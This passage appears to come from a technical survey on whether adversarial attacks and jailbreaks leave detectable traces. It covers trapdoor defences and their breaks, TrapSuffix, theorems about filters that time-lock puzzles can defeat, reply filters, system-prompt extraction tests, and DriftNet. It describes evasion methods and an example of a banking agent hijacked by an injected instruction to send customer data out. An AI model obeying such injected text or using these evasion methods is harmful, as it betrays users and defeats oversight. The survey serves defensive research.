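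$$\min_\theta \; \ell\left(y, F_\theta(x)\right) + \lambda\, \ell\left(y_t, F_\theta(x + \Delta)\right)$$

The first term trains the classifier $F_\theta$ to label ordinary images correctly. The second trains it to respond to the pattern, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The defender then averages the classifier's activations over many images that contain the pattern to get the trapdoor's signature. The detector flags a new image if its activations point in nearly the same direction as the signature for its predicted class.

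With a trapdoor for every class, the detector caught at least 94% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate, across six attack methods and four datasets. The classifiers' accuracy on normal images fell by at most about one percentage point. When a classifier had no trapdoors, the attacked images didn't stand out from normal ones in this way, so the trapdoors had created the trace.

A match is also a trace of the objective. Each class has its own signature, so a match with the signature for "cat" suggests both that someone tampered with the image and that the attack led the model to label it "cat".

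Shan and colleagues proved that an attack whose activations closely resemble those of a trapdoor will probably succeed. They acknowledge that this does not show that every successful attack resembles one. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, showed that many successful attacks don't. He optimized images to get the wrong label and avoid the trapdoor's signature, while keeping the changes within the original size limit. The detector's AUROC fell to 0.02, far worse than guessing, and at a 10% false positive rate it caught none of the attacks. The work took two and a half hours. Carlini reports that the defence also failed against an attacker who didn't know the signature.

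He also gives a more general reason to doubt any single signature. Suppose an image has two adversarial versions whose activations are at right angles. No signature can have a cosine similarity above about 0.71 with both, so a detector that requires a closer match must miss at least one.

The break was partial because Shan and colleagues had changed the defence in response, and Carlini didn't test the new version. The new version uses several trapdoors per class and compares only a random sample of the activations. In Shan and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, an attacker who knew the signature succeeded about 40% of the time when the defence sampled 5% of the activations, down from nearly 90%. In 2021, Bryniarski and colleagues attacked a version with random sampling on CIFAR-10. Their attack succeeded every time at a 5% false positive rate, compared with the 2% attack success rate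 reported for the defence.

### Diverting an attack to a twin class

*Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (Lindqvist, 2020) trains a classifier to mislead untargeted attacks. The classifier has two outputs for each class, such as "cat" and "cat twin". It trains on every image twice, once with each label, so it gives both outputs a high probability. An untargeted attack that looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label usually moves the image from "cat" to "cat twin" and stops. The defender adds the two probabilities and still gets "cat".

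On CIFAR-10, the defended classifier was right 86.2% of the time under the Carlini–Wagner attack, compared with 84.3% for an ordinary classifier of the same design on clean images. In this case the planted trace reveals the original class, which the defender needs.

The defence depends on the attack treating the twin as a wrong answer. An attacker who combined each pair of outputs, as the defender does, would have no reason to stop at the twin. For attacks such as PGD, which don't look for the smallest perturbation, the defender also has to train on examples of the same attack.

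### TrapSuffix

*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of trapdoors to language models. It aims to make a suffix search either fail or produce a suffix containing tokens that the defender recognizes. TRAP, described earlier, has a similar name but uses an optimized suffix to identify a model.

They start by choosing 100 trap tokens that are rare in normal text. In the Qwen and Llama models they used, for example, "String" without a leading space is a different and much rarer token than "String" with one. For each harmful question, they generate a random suffix $S$ and a copy $S'$ with trap tokens swapped in. Then they fine-tune a small set of added weights on these pairs and on ordinary instructions, which help preserve the model's general abilities.

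Let $L(S)$ be the attacker's loss for suffix $S$, which falls as the harmful reply becomes more likely. One part of the training makes the trap suffix's loss lower than the random suffix's by a margin of 0.42. Another raises the trap suffix's loss so that it doesn't produce a harmful reply. These seem to conflict, but added together they simplify to

$$\max\left(0,\; L(S') - L(S) + 0.42\right) + \left(2.0 - L(S')\right) = 2.0 - \min\left(L(S'),\; L(S) - 0.42\right)$$

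Training reduces this total by raising whichever of $L(S')$ and $L(S) - 0.42$ is smaller. If the random suffix's loss is 1.5 and the trap suffix's is 1.3, the smaller value is 1.5 − 0.42 = 1.08, so training raises the random suffix's loss first. Once that reaches 1.72, both losses have to rise together. This is meant to make harmful replies unlikely with either suffix, but slightly more likely with trap tokens, so that a search that follows the loss moves towards those tokens.

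Two more parts of the training target the search. One changes the gradients so that a trap token looks like the best replacement at each step. The other trains the model to give a harmless reply, rather than refuse, when the prompt contains a trap token. Some attacks stop as soon as the model no longer refuses, so they end before they get a harmful answer. With AutoDAN, at least 96% of the apparent successes on each model were harmless replies.

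To trace an attack, the defender calculates a traceability score, the share of a prompt's tokens that are in the trap set $\mathcal{T}$:

$$\Phi(P) = \frac{\text{number of tokens of } P \text{ in } \mathcal{T}}{\text{number of tokens of } P}$$

Du and colleagues set the threshold at zero, so one trap token is enough to count a prompt as traced. They chose it as the 80th percentile of scores on harmless text, so up to 20% of that text could score higher, and on Vicuna at least 10% did. Their published "false positive rate" measures how often an attacker wrongly thinks an attack has worked, rather than how often harmless text is counted as traced.

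### How often TrapSuffix stops or traces an attack

Du and colleagues ran five attacks on each of three models, using 100 harmful questions per attack and model. The average success rate fell from 53% without the defence to about 1% with it. The abstract gives the latter as below 0.01%, but the results table shows 0.01 as a fraction. The 1% figure excludes successful jailbreaks that contained a trap token. Including those, 124 of 1,500 attempts succeeded, or about 8%.

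| Attack | Successful jailbreaks | Contained a trap token |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer, designed to work across models | 91 | 91 |
| JSAA, a random search | 15 | 10 |
| GCG | 9 | 4 |
| Probe, a faster version of GCG | 5 | 1 |
| AutoDAN | 4 | 3 |

The published tracing rate of 87.9% depends heavily on the Transfer attack. For the other four attacks, 18 of the 33 successful jailbreaks (55%) were traced. One stated goal of the defence is that a jailbreak can succeed only if it contains the planted trace, and the 15 untraced successes violate this goal. The large drop in successful attacks is more impressive than the tracing rate, although the training and test questions apparently came from the same set of 100.

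The adaptive tests used only GCG on a Qwen model. The attacker knew some or all of the trap tokens and kept them out of the search. When the attacker avoided 20% of the trap tokens, 64% of the resulting suffixes still contained at least one of the others. That share fell to 25% when the attacker avoided 80% of them, and to zero when the attacker avoided them all. None of these attacks got a harmful answer, even when the attacker knew all the trap tokens and ran the search for up to 4,000 steps.

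An attacker who knows all the trap tokens can therefore remove the trace. But since none of these suffixes worked, the test doesn't show whether a successful suffix would have needed trap tokens. The test also used only 25 questions, and zero successes out of 25 is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 11%. GCG was a fairly weak attack on this model even before the defence, succeeding on 28% of questions compared with 94% for JSAA. A stronger adaptive attack, such as a version of JSAA that avoids trap tokens, would be more informative.

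### What a planted trace is evidence of

A planted trace mainly shows that an attacker optimized against a particular model or a close copy of it. Shan and colleagues tested this by removing a trapdoor from a traffic-sign classifier and attacking the cleaned copy. Their detector caught only 7.42% of the resulting images, but images made this way worked on the original classifiers at most 6.7% of the time. When an attacker trained a substitute by querying the protected classifier, the substitute inherited the trapdoor, and the detector caught over 95% of the attacks made with it.

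Planted traps might therefore help with searches that leave no query record. If a company released an open-weight model with traps in it, suffixes optimized on that model might still contain trap tokens when someone used them elsewhere. Du and colleagues found this for suffixes optimized on their protected Qwen and Vicuna models, but not for those from Llama. The Qwen suffixes also worked on some other models, including 51% of the time on Yi. The trap tokens would then be a trace of method, pointing to the model the attacker had used. Du and colleagues leave identifying the source model this way to future work, and an attacker could avoid it by choosing an open model without traps.

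The absence of a planted trace is only weak evidence that an input wasn't optimized, since the attacker may have used another model or avoided the trap. Finding a trace doesn't always reveal the objective either. An image trapdoor can identify the target class because the defender planted a different one for each class. TrapSuffix, however, uses the same set of trap tokens for every harmful question, so finding one in a suffix wouldn't reveal what the attacker had asked for.

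## Which traces must exist: what is proved, and what outputs show

Only a proof can show that every attack must leave a trace, and the available proofs mostly show that attacks can leave little trace.

### Attacks that read like ordinary requests

A short calculation gives the simplest limit. Suppose a chatbot answers or refuses a certain request depending on the wording. An attacker draws phrasings at random from those that ordinary people would use, and keeps the ones that work. Let $Q(x)$ be the probability of drawing phrasing $x$, and let $p$ be the fraction of draws that succeed. Among the phrasings the attacker keeps, the probability of $x$ is

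$$A(x) = \frac{Q(x)}{p} \;\text{ if } x \text{ succeeds, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

No phrasing is therefore more than $1/p$ times likelier among the attacks than among ordinary phrasings. Now take any test that flags a fraction $a$ of ordinary phrasings, which is its false positive rate. The attacks it catches are the flagged phrasings that also succeed, so

$$A(\text{flagged}) = \frac{Q(\text{flagged and successful})}{p} \le \frac{a}{p}$$

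If half of all phrasings succeed, a test with a false positive rate of 1% catches at most 2% of the attacks. If one phrasing in 1,000 succeeds, a test with a false positive rate of 0.01% catches at most 10%. This limit holds for any test based only on the phrasing, however much computing power it uses. The attacks all succeed, but they aren't certain to share any other property.

This calculation is an illustration, not a published theorem. Its false positives are ordinary phrasings of the same request, and a filter that recognized the request's subject could flag every phrasing, whether or not it worked. The calculation therefore limits traces of tampering but not traces of the objective.

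The bound also has little bearing on gradient attacks, which need not resemble ordinary draws. Almost nobody would type a GCG suffix by chance, and random noise hardly ever changes an image's label, so in both cases $p$ is close to zero and the bound sets no practical limit on detection. A detector that catches nearly all GCG or PGD attacks therefore doesn't contradict it. But choosing the phrasings that work is also a crude way to optimize for the attacker's objective, and it need not leave much evidence in the text. Some real attacks are similar, such as the fluent jailbreaks in *Breaking the Assumptions* that never set off a perplexity filter.

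The bound applies to one input at a time. For a defender who sees $n$ independent attacks together, the limit is $a/p^n$. With $p = 0.5$ and a 1% false positive rate, the limit rises from 2% for one attack to 32% for five, and there is no limit for seven or more. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), an early paper on image attacks, tested inputs in groups, using a statistical test that needed between 10 and 100 images to tell confidently that a set contained adversarial ones. Defenders seldom receive attacks in groups, although the queries from a single account might form one.

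### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr's theorem covers the case that the calculation leaves out, in which an attacker may use any perturbation up to a size limit. Tramèr treats a detector as a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ for an image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or rejects. From any such detector, he builds a classifier that never rejects and is right for every image within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$. Given an image $\hat x$, the classifier does the following:

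1. It runs the detector on $\hat x$. If the detector gives a label, the classifier outputs that label.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the classifier searches the images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs that image's label.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to get $\hat x$. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, its label is correct, because $\hat x$ is well within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If the detector rejects it, the search is certain to find something, because $x$ itself lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts $x$. The search may find some other image $x'$ first, but

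$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

The detector correctly labels every image this close to $x$ that it doesn't reject. It accepted $x'$, so its label for $x'$ is correct.

Tramèr compares the argument to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender uses only two messages, 000 and 111. Turning one into the other takes three flipped digits, so a receiver who rejects everything else will notice any one or two flips. If the receiver gets 010 and knows that at most one digit has flipped, the sender must have sent 000, because 111 is two flips away. A code that can detect two errors can therefore correct one.

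The classifier is far too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if each can move by up to four levels in either direction, the search covers as many as $9^{3072}$ images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. But the theorem shows that, with unlimited computing power, a defender could use a fully robust detector to recover the correct label as well as detect tampering, for any perturbation up to half the size the detector can handle. In a targeted attack, the undefended model's output would also show which class the attacker wanted.

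Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ gives a slow detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$, which rejects an image whenever some other image within $\varepsilon/2$ would get a different label. Apart from computing time and the factor of two, detecting perturbations is exactly as hard as classifying images correctly in spite of them. Results for defences with a mathematical guarantee for each image match this closely. On CIFAR-10, the best guaranteed classifier that Tramèr considered correctly classified 39% of images under changes of up to 4/255, and a guaranteed detector handled 37% at 8/255. When both limits doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%.

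### What 14 detectors implied

Tramèr used the theorem to check whether published detection results were plausible. He calculated the robust accuracy implied by the results for each of 14 detectors, usually by starting at 100% and subtracting the detector's false positive rate, the share of attacks it missed and its error rate on ordinary images. He then compared this figure with the robust accuracy of the best classifier known at half the perturbation size. Researchers had tested robust classifiers much more thoroughly than detectors, so the classifiers gave him a firmer standard.

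The 12 detectors that implied a better classifier than any then known often did so by a wide margin, though none of their papers reported a breakthrough in classification. The detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality implied at least 99% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 72% for the best real classifier. On CIFAR-10, a detector that Miller and colleagues published in 2019 implied at least 75%, compared with 30%.

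Raghuram and colleagues reported in 2021 that their detector missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks on images of digits, with perturbations of length up to 8.9. That result could hardly have been right, because 8.9 is longer than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom can usually replace a 3 with a genuine 8, and nothing in the resulting image would be unusual. The attack in the original test must have been much weaker than the worst case.

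Most of the 14 papers tested only non-adaptive attacks. Tramèr treats their results as estimates for all attacks, though some of the designers may have meant to claim less. Many of the detectors probably catch the attacks they were tested on, but Carlini and Wagner, among others, have completely broken many of these detectors.

The theorem doesn't rule out robust detectors, because it doesn't rule out robust classifiers, which human vision suggests are possible. It also allows for detectors that reliably catch non-adaptive attackers, who may be most of the attackers a service meets. There might even be a way to build slow classifiers that are much more robust than fast ones, though Tramèr knows of none, and the evidence he cites suggests that robustness is limited more by training data than by computing power.

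The theorem also doesn't cover some attacks because it requires a proper measure of distance. For example, adversarial patches replace one part of an image entirely, and researchers measure them by how many neighbouring pixels they cover. This measure doesn't obey the inequality used in the proof. The theorem applies even less to jailbreaks, because the attacker can write any prompt and there may be no original to measure from.

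### Traces that exist but nobody can read

Tramèr's classifier has unlimited computing time, which no real defender has. In some cases from cryptography, an attack leaves a perfect trace that no defender can read in a reasonable time. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) describes a simple case.

In this artificial task, every natural input consists of a public encryption key, a single bit (0 or 1) and an encrypted copy of that bit. The correct label is the bit that was encrypted. The task is easy to learn because a model can read the plain copy. The attacker sends inputs in which the plain bit is random, so it differs from the encrypted bit half the time. Anyone with the secret key would see the mismatch. A defender without the key mislabels half of the attacker's inputs and can't tell the attacker's inputs from natural ones.

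Gluch and colleagues also prove a general result for classification. Any task that a model can learn efficiently enough has at least one of the following:

- an attack that fools every defender with much less computing power than the attacker (less than about the square root), using inputs that those defenders can hardly tell from natural ones;
- a defence that withstands every attacker with that much less computing power than the defender.

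The proof treats attack and defence as a game. The defender's score is the chance of labelling an input correctly plus a measure of how well its flags separate attacks from natural inputs. A classic theorem about such games shows that either the attacker has a mixed strategy that keeps the score low against every defender, or the defender has one that keeps it high against every attacker. The attacker's strategy gives the attack, and the defender's can be turned into the defence.

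The guarantee is weak in practice. With one choice of settings, the defence may get up to 54% of the attacker's inputs wrong, or may flag them at a rate only a tenth of a percentage point from the natural rate. The argument also depends on each input having one correct label, because the defence treats disagreement between two models as a sign of error. A chatbot prompt can have many valid answers. For such tasks, Gluch and colleagues construct an example in which neither the attack nor the defence exists when the gap in computing power is slightly smaller.

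### Prompts that no fast filter can recognize

Companies often put a small filter that takes little compute in front of a large language model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if time-lock puzzles exist, such a filter can't work for every possible model. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a set number of steps to solve, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the previous one.

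In the best-known kind, the solver must find the remainder when $r^{2^t}$ is divided by $n$, the product of two secret prime numbers. Suppose $r = 2$, $t = 10$ and $n = 77$. The solver squares 2 ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time, and ends up with 16. The puzzle's maker knows that $77 = 7 \times 11$, so they can replace the exponent $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ with its remainder after division by $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$. That remainder is 4, and $2^4 = 16$. In a real puzzle, $n$ is too large for the solver to factor, and $t$ can be as large as the maker likes.

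The proof uses the fact that a language model writes text by making random choices between likely tokens. The adversarial prompt generator replaces the random numbers behind those choices with a puzzle and a harmful instruction encrypted with the puzzle's solution. Both look random, so the resulting prompt has almost exactly the same statistics as an ordinary one. The target model recovers the puzzle and the encrypted instruction from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can hardly do better than guess which prompts are adversarial.

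Ball and colleagues constructed this target model for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. It behaves normally on almost all innocent prompts, but it has a built-in procedure for finding hidden puzzles. In the formal version, it also has a list of the short harmful prompts that a puzzle may contain. Nobody would train a chatbot this way by accident. So although the theorem shows that no fast filter can protect every possible model, a particular filter may still protect a particular chatbot.

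The result is still worth taking seriously. Ball and colleagues point out that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, as in the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a programme on the Ethereum blockchain. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) restates the theorem and moves from theory to filters that companies use.

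The construction hides the objective from the filter but can't remove it, because the target model must be able to recover the instruction. Similarly, a defender could learn the number hidden in TRAP's suffixes by running the right model. A defender who observes what the model does with a prompt has information that a fast filter on the prompt lacks.

### Filters that read the reply

By definition, a successful attack produces the output the attacker wanted. The output is therefore the only place where a trace of the objective must exist, although a defender may not recognize it.

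*Logit-Gap Steering* compares looking for this trace with looking for unusual text. It tested three kinds of suffix on 13 open models: random characters, GCG suffixes, and suffixes built from tokens to which the model assigned high probability. Each attack used eight suffixes per request and counted as successful if any worked. One defence rejected prompts with high perplexity, and the other checked the replies with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3.

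| Suffixes | Typical perplexity | Success, no filter | Success, perplexity filter | Success, reply filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 871 | 54.4% | 52.7% | 6.1% |
| GCG | 18,000 to 689,000 | 64.7% | 1.0% | 8.5% |
| Likely tokens | mostly 18 to 42 | 76.9% | 76.0% | 17.5% |

The reply filter greatly reduced all three attacks, with a block rate of 52% to 56% for each, so it apparently responds to what the model wrote and not to how the attacker elicited it. The reply is therefore a trace of the objective but not of the method. It isn't a trace of tampering either, since a model that answered a direct request would give the same reply.

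The reply filter did worse than these averages on the largest Qwen2.5 model, which resisted most attacks well. There it only cut the success rate of the likely-token suffixes from 37.9% to 30.4%. Using both filters together didn't help much against these suffixes, which still succeeded about 17% of the time on average. None of the three attacks was designed to account for the reply filter, so an attacker who adapts to it might do better.

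*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on prompts and replies, using 417 harmful requests and a wider range of jailbreaks. The table shows the results for Llama Guard with Mistral 7B, a model with little resistance of its own. DrAttack splits a request into smaller parts that look less harmful.

| Attack | Success, no filter | Prompts flagged | Replies flagged | Passed both checks |
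|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 98% | 67% | 81% | 13% |
| PAIR | 94% | 87% | 76% | 9% |
| TAP | 98% | 87% | 69% | 8% |
| DrAttack | 67% | 58% | 31% | 26% |

The replies weren't consistently easier to recognize than the prompts. This makes sense for attacks such as PAIR and TAP, because their prompts usually still have to convey the request. Checking both worked better than checking either alone. The last column overstates how many attacks succeeded, since it includes attempts that passed the filters but didn't get a harmful answer.

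Xin and colleagues found that nearly every jailbreak they tried could be detected by at least one filter, and they conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. But a service that rejected everything any filter flagged would also reject all the harmless text that any filter flagged by mistake, and they say that the balance between catching attacks and passing harmless text still needs improvement.

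### When the objective is an exact string

Judging an output should be easiest when the attacker wants something specific. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secret codes in a model's system prompt and built an automated attacker to extract them. The attacker used the model's replies to revise its prompts for up to 500 rounds. Five defences that relied on instructions to the model or on screening its input each failed in fewer than 300 rounds. A simple program that blocked any reply containing part of the system prompt allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks, including runs that combined it with the other defences.

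The zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Deep and colleagues counted a leak only if the reply contained a secret, the chatbot's assigned name or at least seven consecutive words of the system prompt, and the filter looked for much the same strings. A reply that conveyed a secret in altered form could have passed the filter and escaped the count. Most of the researchers also work for a company that sells tools for testing such defences. Still, the experiment shows that detection is much simpler when the defender knows in advance exactly what the attacker wants, because the filter didn't have to interpret the prompt or recognize any sign of optimization.

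### Reading an agent's actions

When a language model works as an agent, reading emails or moving money on a user's behalf, its actions are outputs too. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, September 2026) looks for successful prompt injections in the log of those actions.

Each step in the log records the agent's stated reasoning, the tool it used, and the tool's inputs and output. DriftNet converts this text into an embedding and adds four numbers that describe whether the action involved an email address or website, and whether these were outside the user's known contacts. A small neural network uses the whole sequence to predict whether an injection took control of the agent. It also labels each step as ordinary, as the point where the injection entered, as hijacked, or as containing an injection that the agent resisted.

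In one example, a banking agent looks up the fees on a loan. The tool's output includes an instruction to send the customer's sensitive information to an outside "security audit" address. The lookup itself is harmless. In the next step, the agent adds the address as a beneficiary, and that step counts as hijacked.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested DriftNet on 1,722 logs and compared it with a simple classifier that used suspicious keywords and counts of outside recipients.

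| Kind of log | Number | Flagged by simple classifier | Flagged by DriftNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent obeyed an injection | 775 | 57.9% | 98.5% |
| Agent resisted an injection | 218 | 17.0% | 0% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking | 204 | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary | 525 | 9.0% | 1.5% |

The logs in the second row contain real injections, but the agent continued with the user's task, so DriftNet flagged none of them. The simple classifier often flagged these logs because of the injections' wording. DriftNet also caught 98.6% of the cases in which the agent did only a little for the attacker and then recovered, compared with 11.1% for the simple classifier.

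DriftNet found the exact step where the injection entered in 98.7% of the successful attacks. It doesn't output the attacker's goal, but an operator who reads the steps it marks as hijacked can see where the agent sent the data or which account it changed. Those actions are a fairly direct trace of the objective, and the operator doesn't need access to the agent's weights or activations to see them.

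DriftNet would probably do worse in real use. A single language model wrote all the logs, which are only 3 to 11 steps long, and none of the injections came from an optimization search. The fictional user's identity is also an accidental clue to the answer. Guessing each user's most common answer in training is right 86.9% of the time, compared with 55.0% for always guessing the more common answer overall. DriftNet's embeddings include names and companies, so some of its accuracy could come from this clue, although the clue can't explain how it finds the right step within a log.

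In 11 of the 12 attacks DriftNet missed, the hijacked actions stayed within the user's own accounts or systems, such as freezing a card or moving an email. Several of its false alarms came from agents that visited outside websites for legitimate reasons. An adaptive attacker might choose actions that stay within the user's accounts or systems, but Pinjari and Saint-Germain didn't test adaptive attackers. If one log in 1,000 contained a successful attack, only about 6% of DriftNet's alarms would be real at these error rates.

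### Where outputs reveal little

Judging outputs works best when the output is bad in itself. But the label "cat" is wrong only if the picture shows something else, and a defender who could tell that reliably wouldn't need to detect the attack. TRAP's suffixes, which make a model answer 314 when asked for a random number, raise the same problem because nothing about that answer is visibly wrong.

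Harm can also be hard to recognize in a long or technical answer. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients. They also prove that some models can produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can tell from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This proof is also artificial, because it defines an output as harmful when a puzzle hidden in it has a certain solution. It doesn't apply where harm is easy to see, and they note that a filter is trivial to build in such cases.

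An attacker can make harm harder to see. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that text filters can miss encoded material and harmful intent spread over several turns of a conversation, and recommends using them only alongside other defences. A filter is usually another neural network, with the same weaknesses as the model it protects. When Nasr and colleagues gave an automated search access to a detector's confidence score, the search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the stand-alone detectors they tested. But an attacker who disguises a reply must still be able to recover what they wanted from it, which limits how much they can disguise it.

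Evidence from outputs also arrives late. According to *Involuntary Jailbreak* (2025), some chat services show a complete answer and then remove it within a few seconds if it is unsafe, by which time the user may have read or copied it. DriftNet works on a recorded log, so it can't block an action before the agent takes it. Its designers suggest running it on unfinished logs, but even then it would flag the injection only after the first hijacked action.

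Failed attempts leave no harmful output. If one phrasing in 1,000 gets past a model's refusals, an attacker will see about 999 refusals for each success, and a filter that checks only for harmful replies will flag none of them. A long run of refusals to one account on the same subject would be evidence of a search and its objective, but none of these studies tried to use it.
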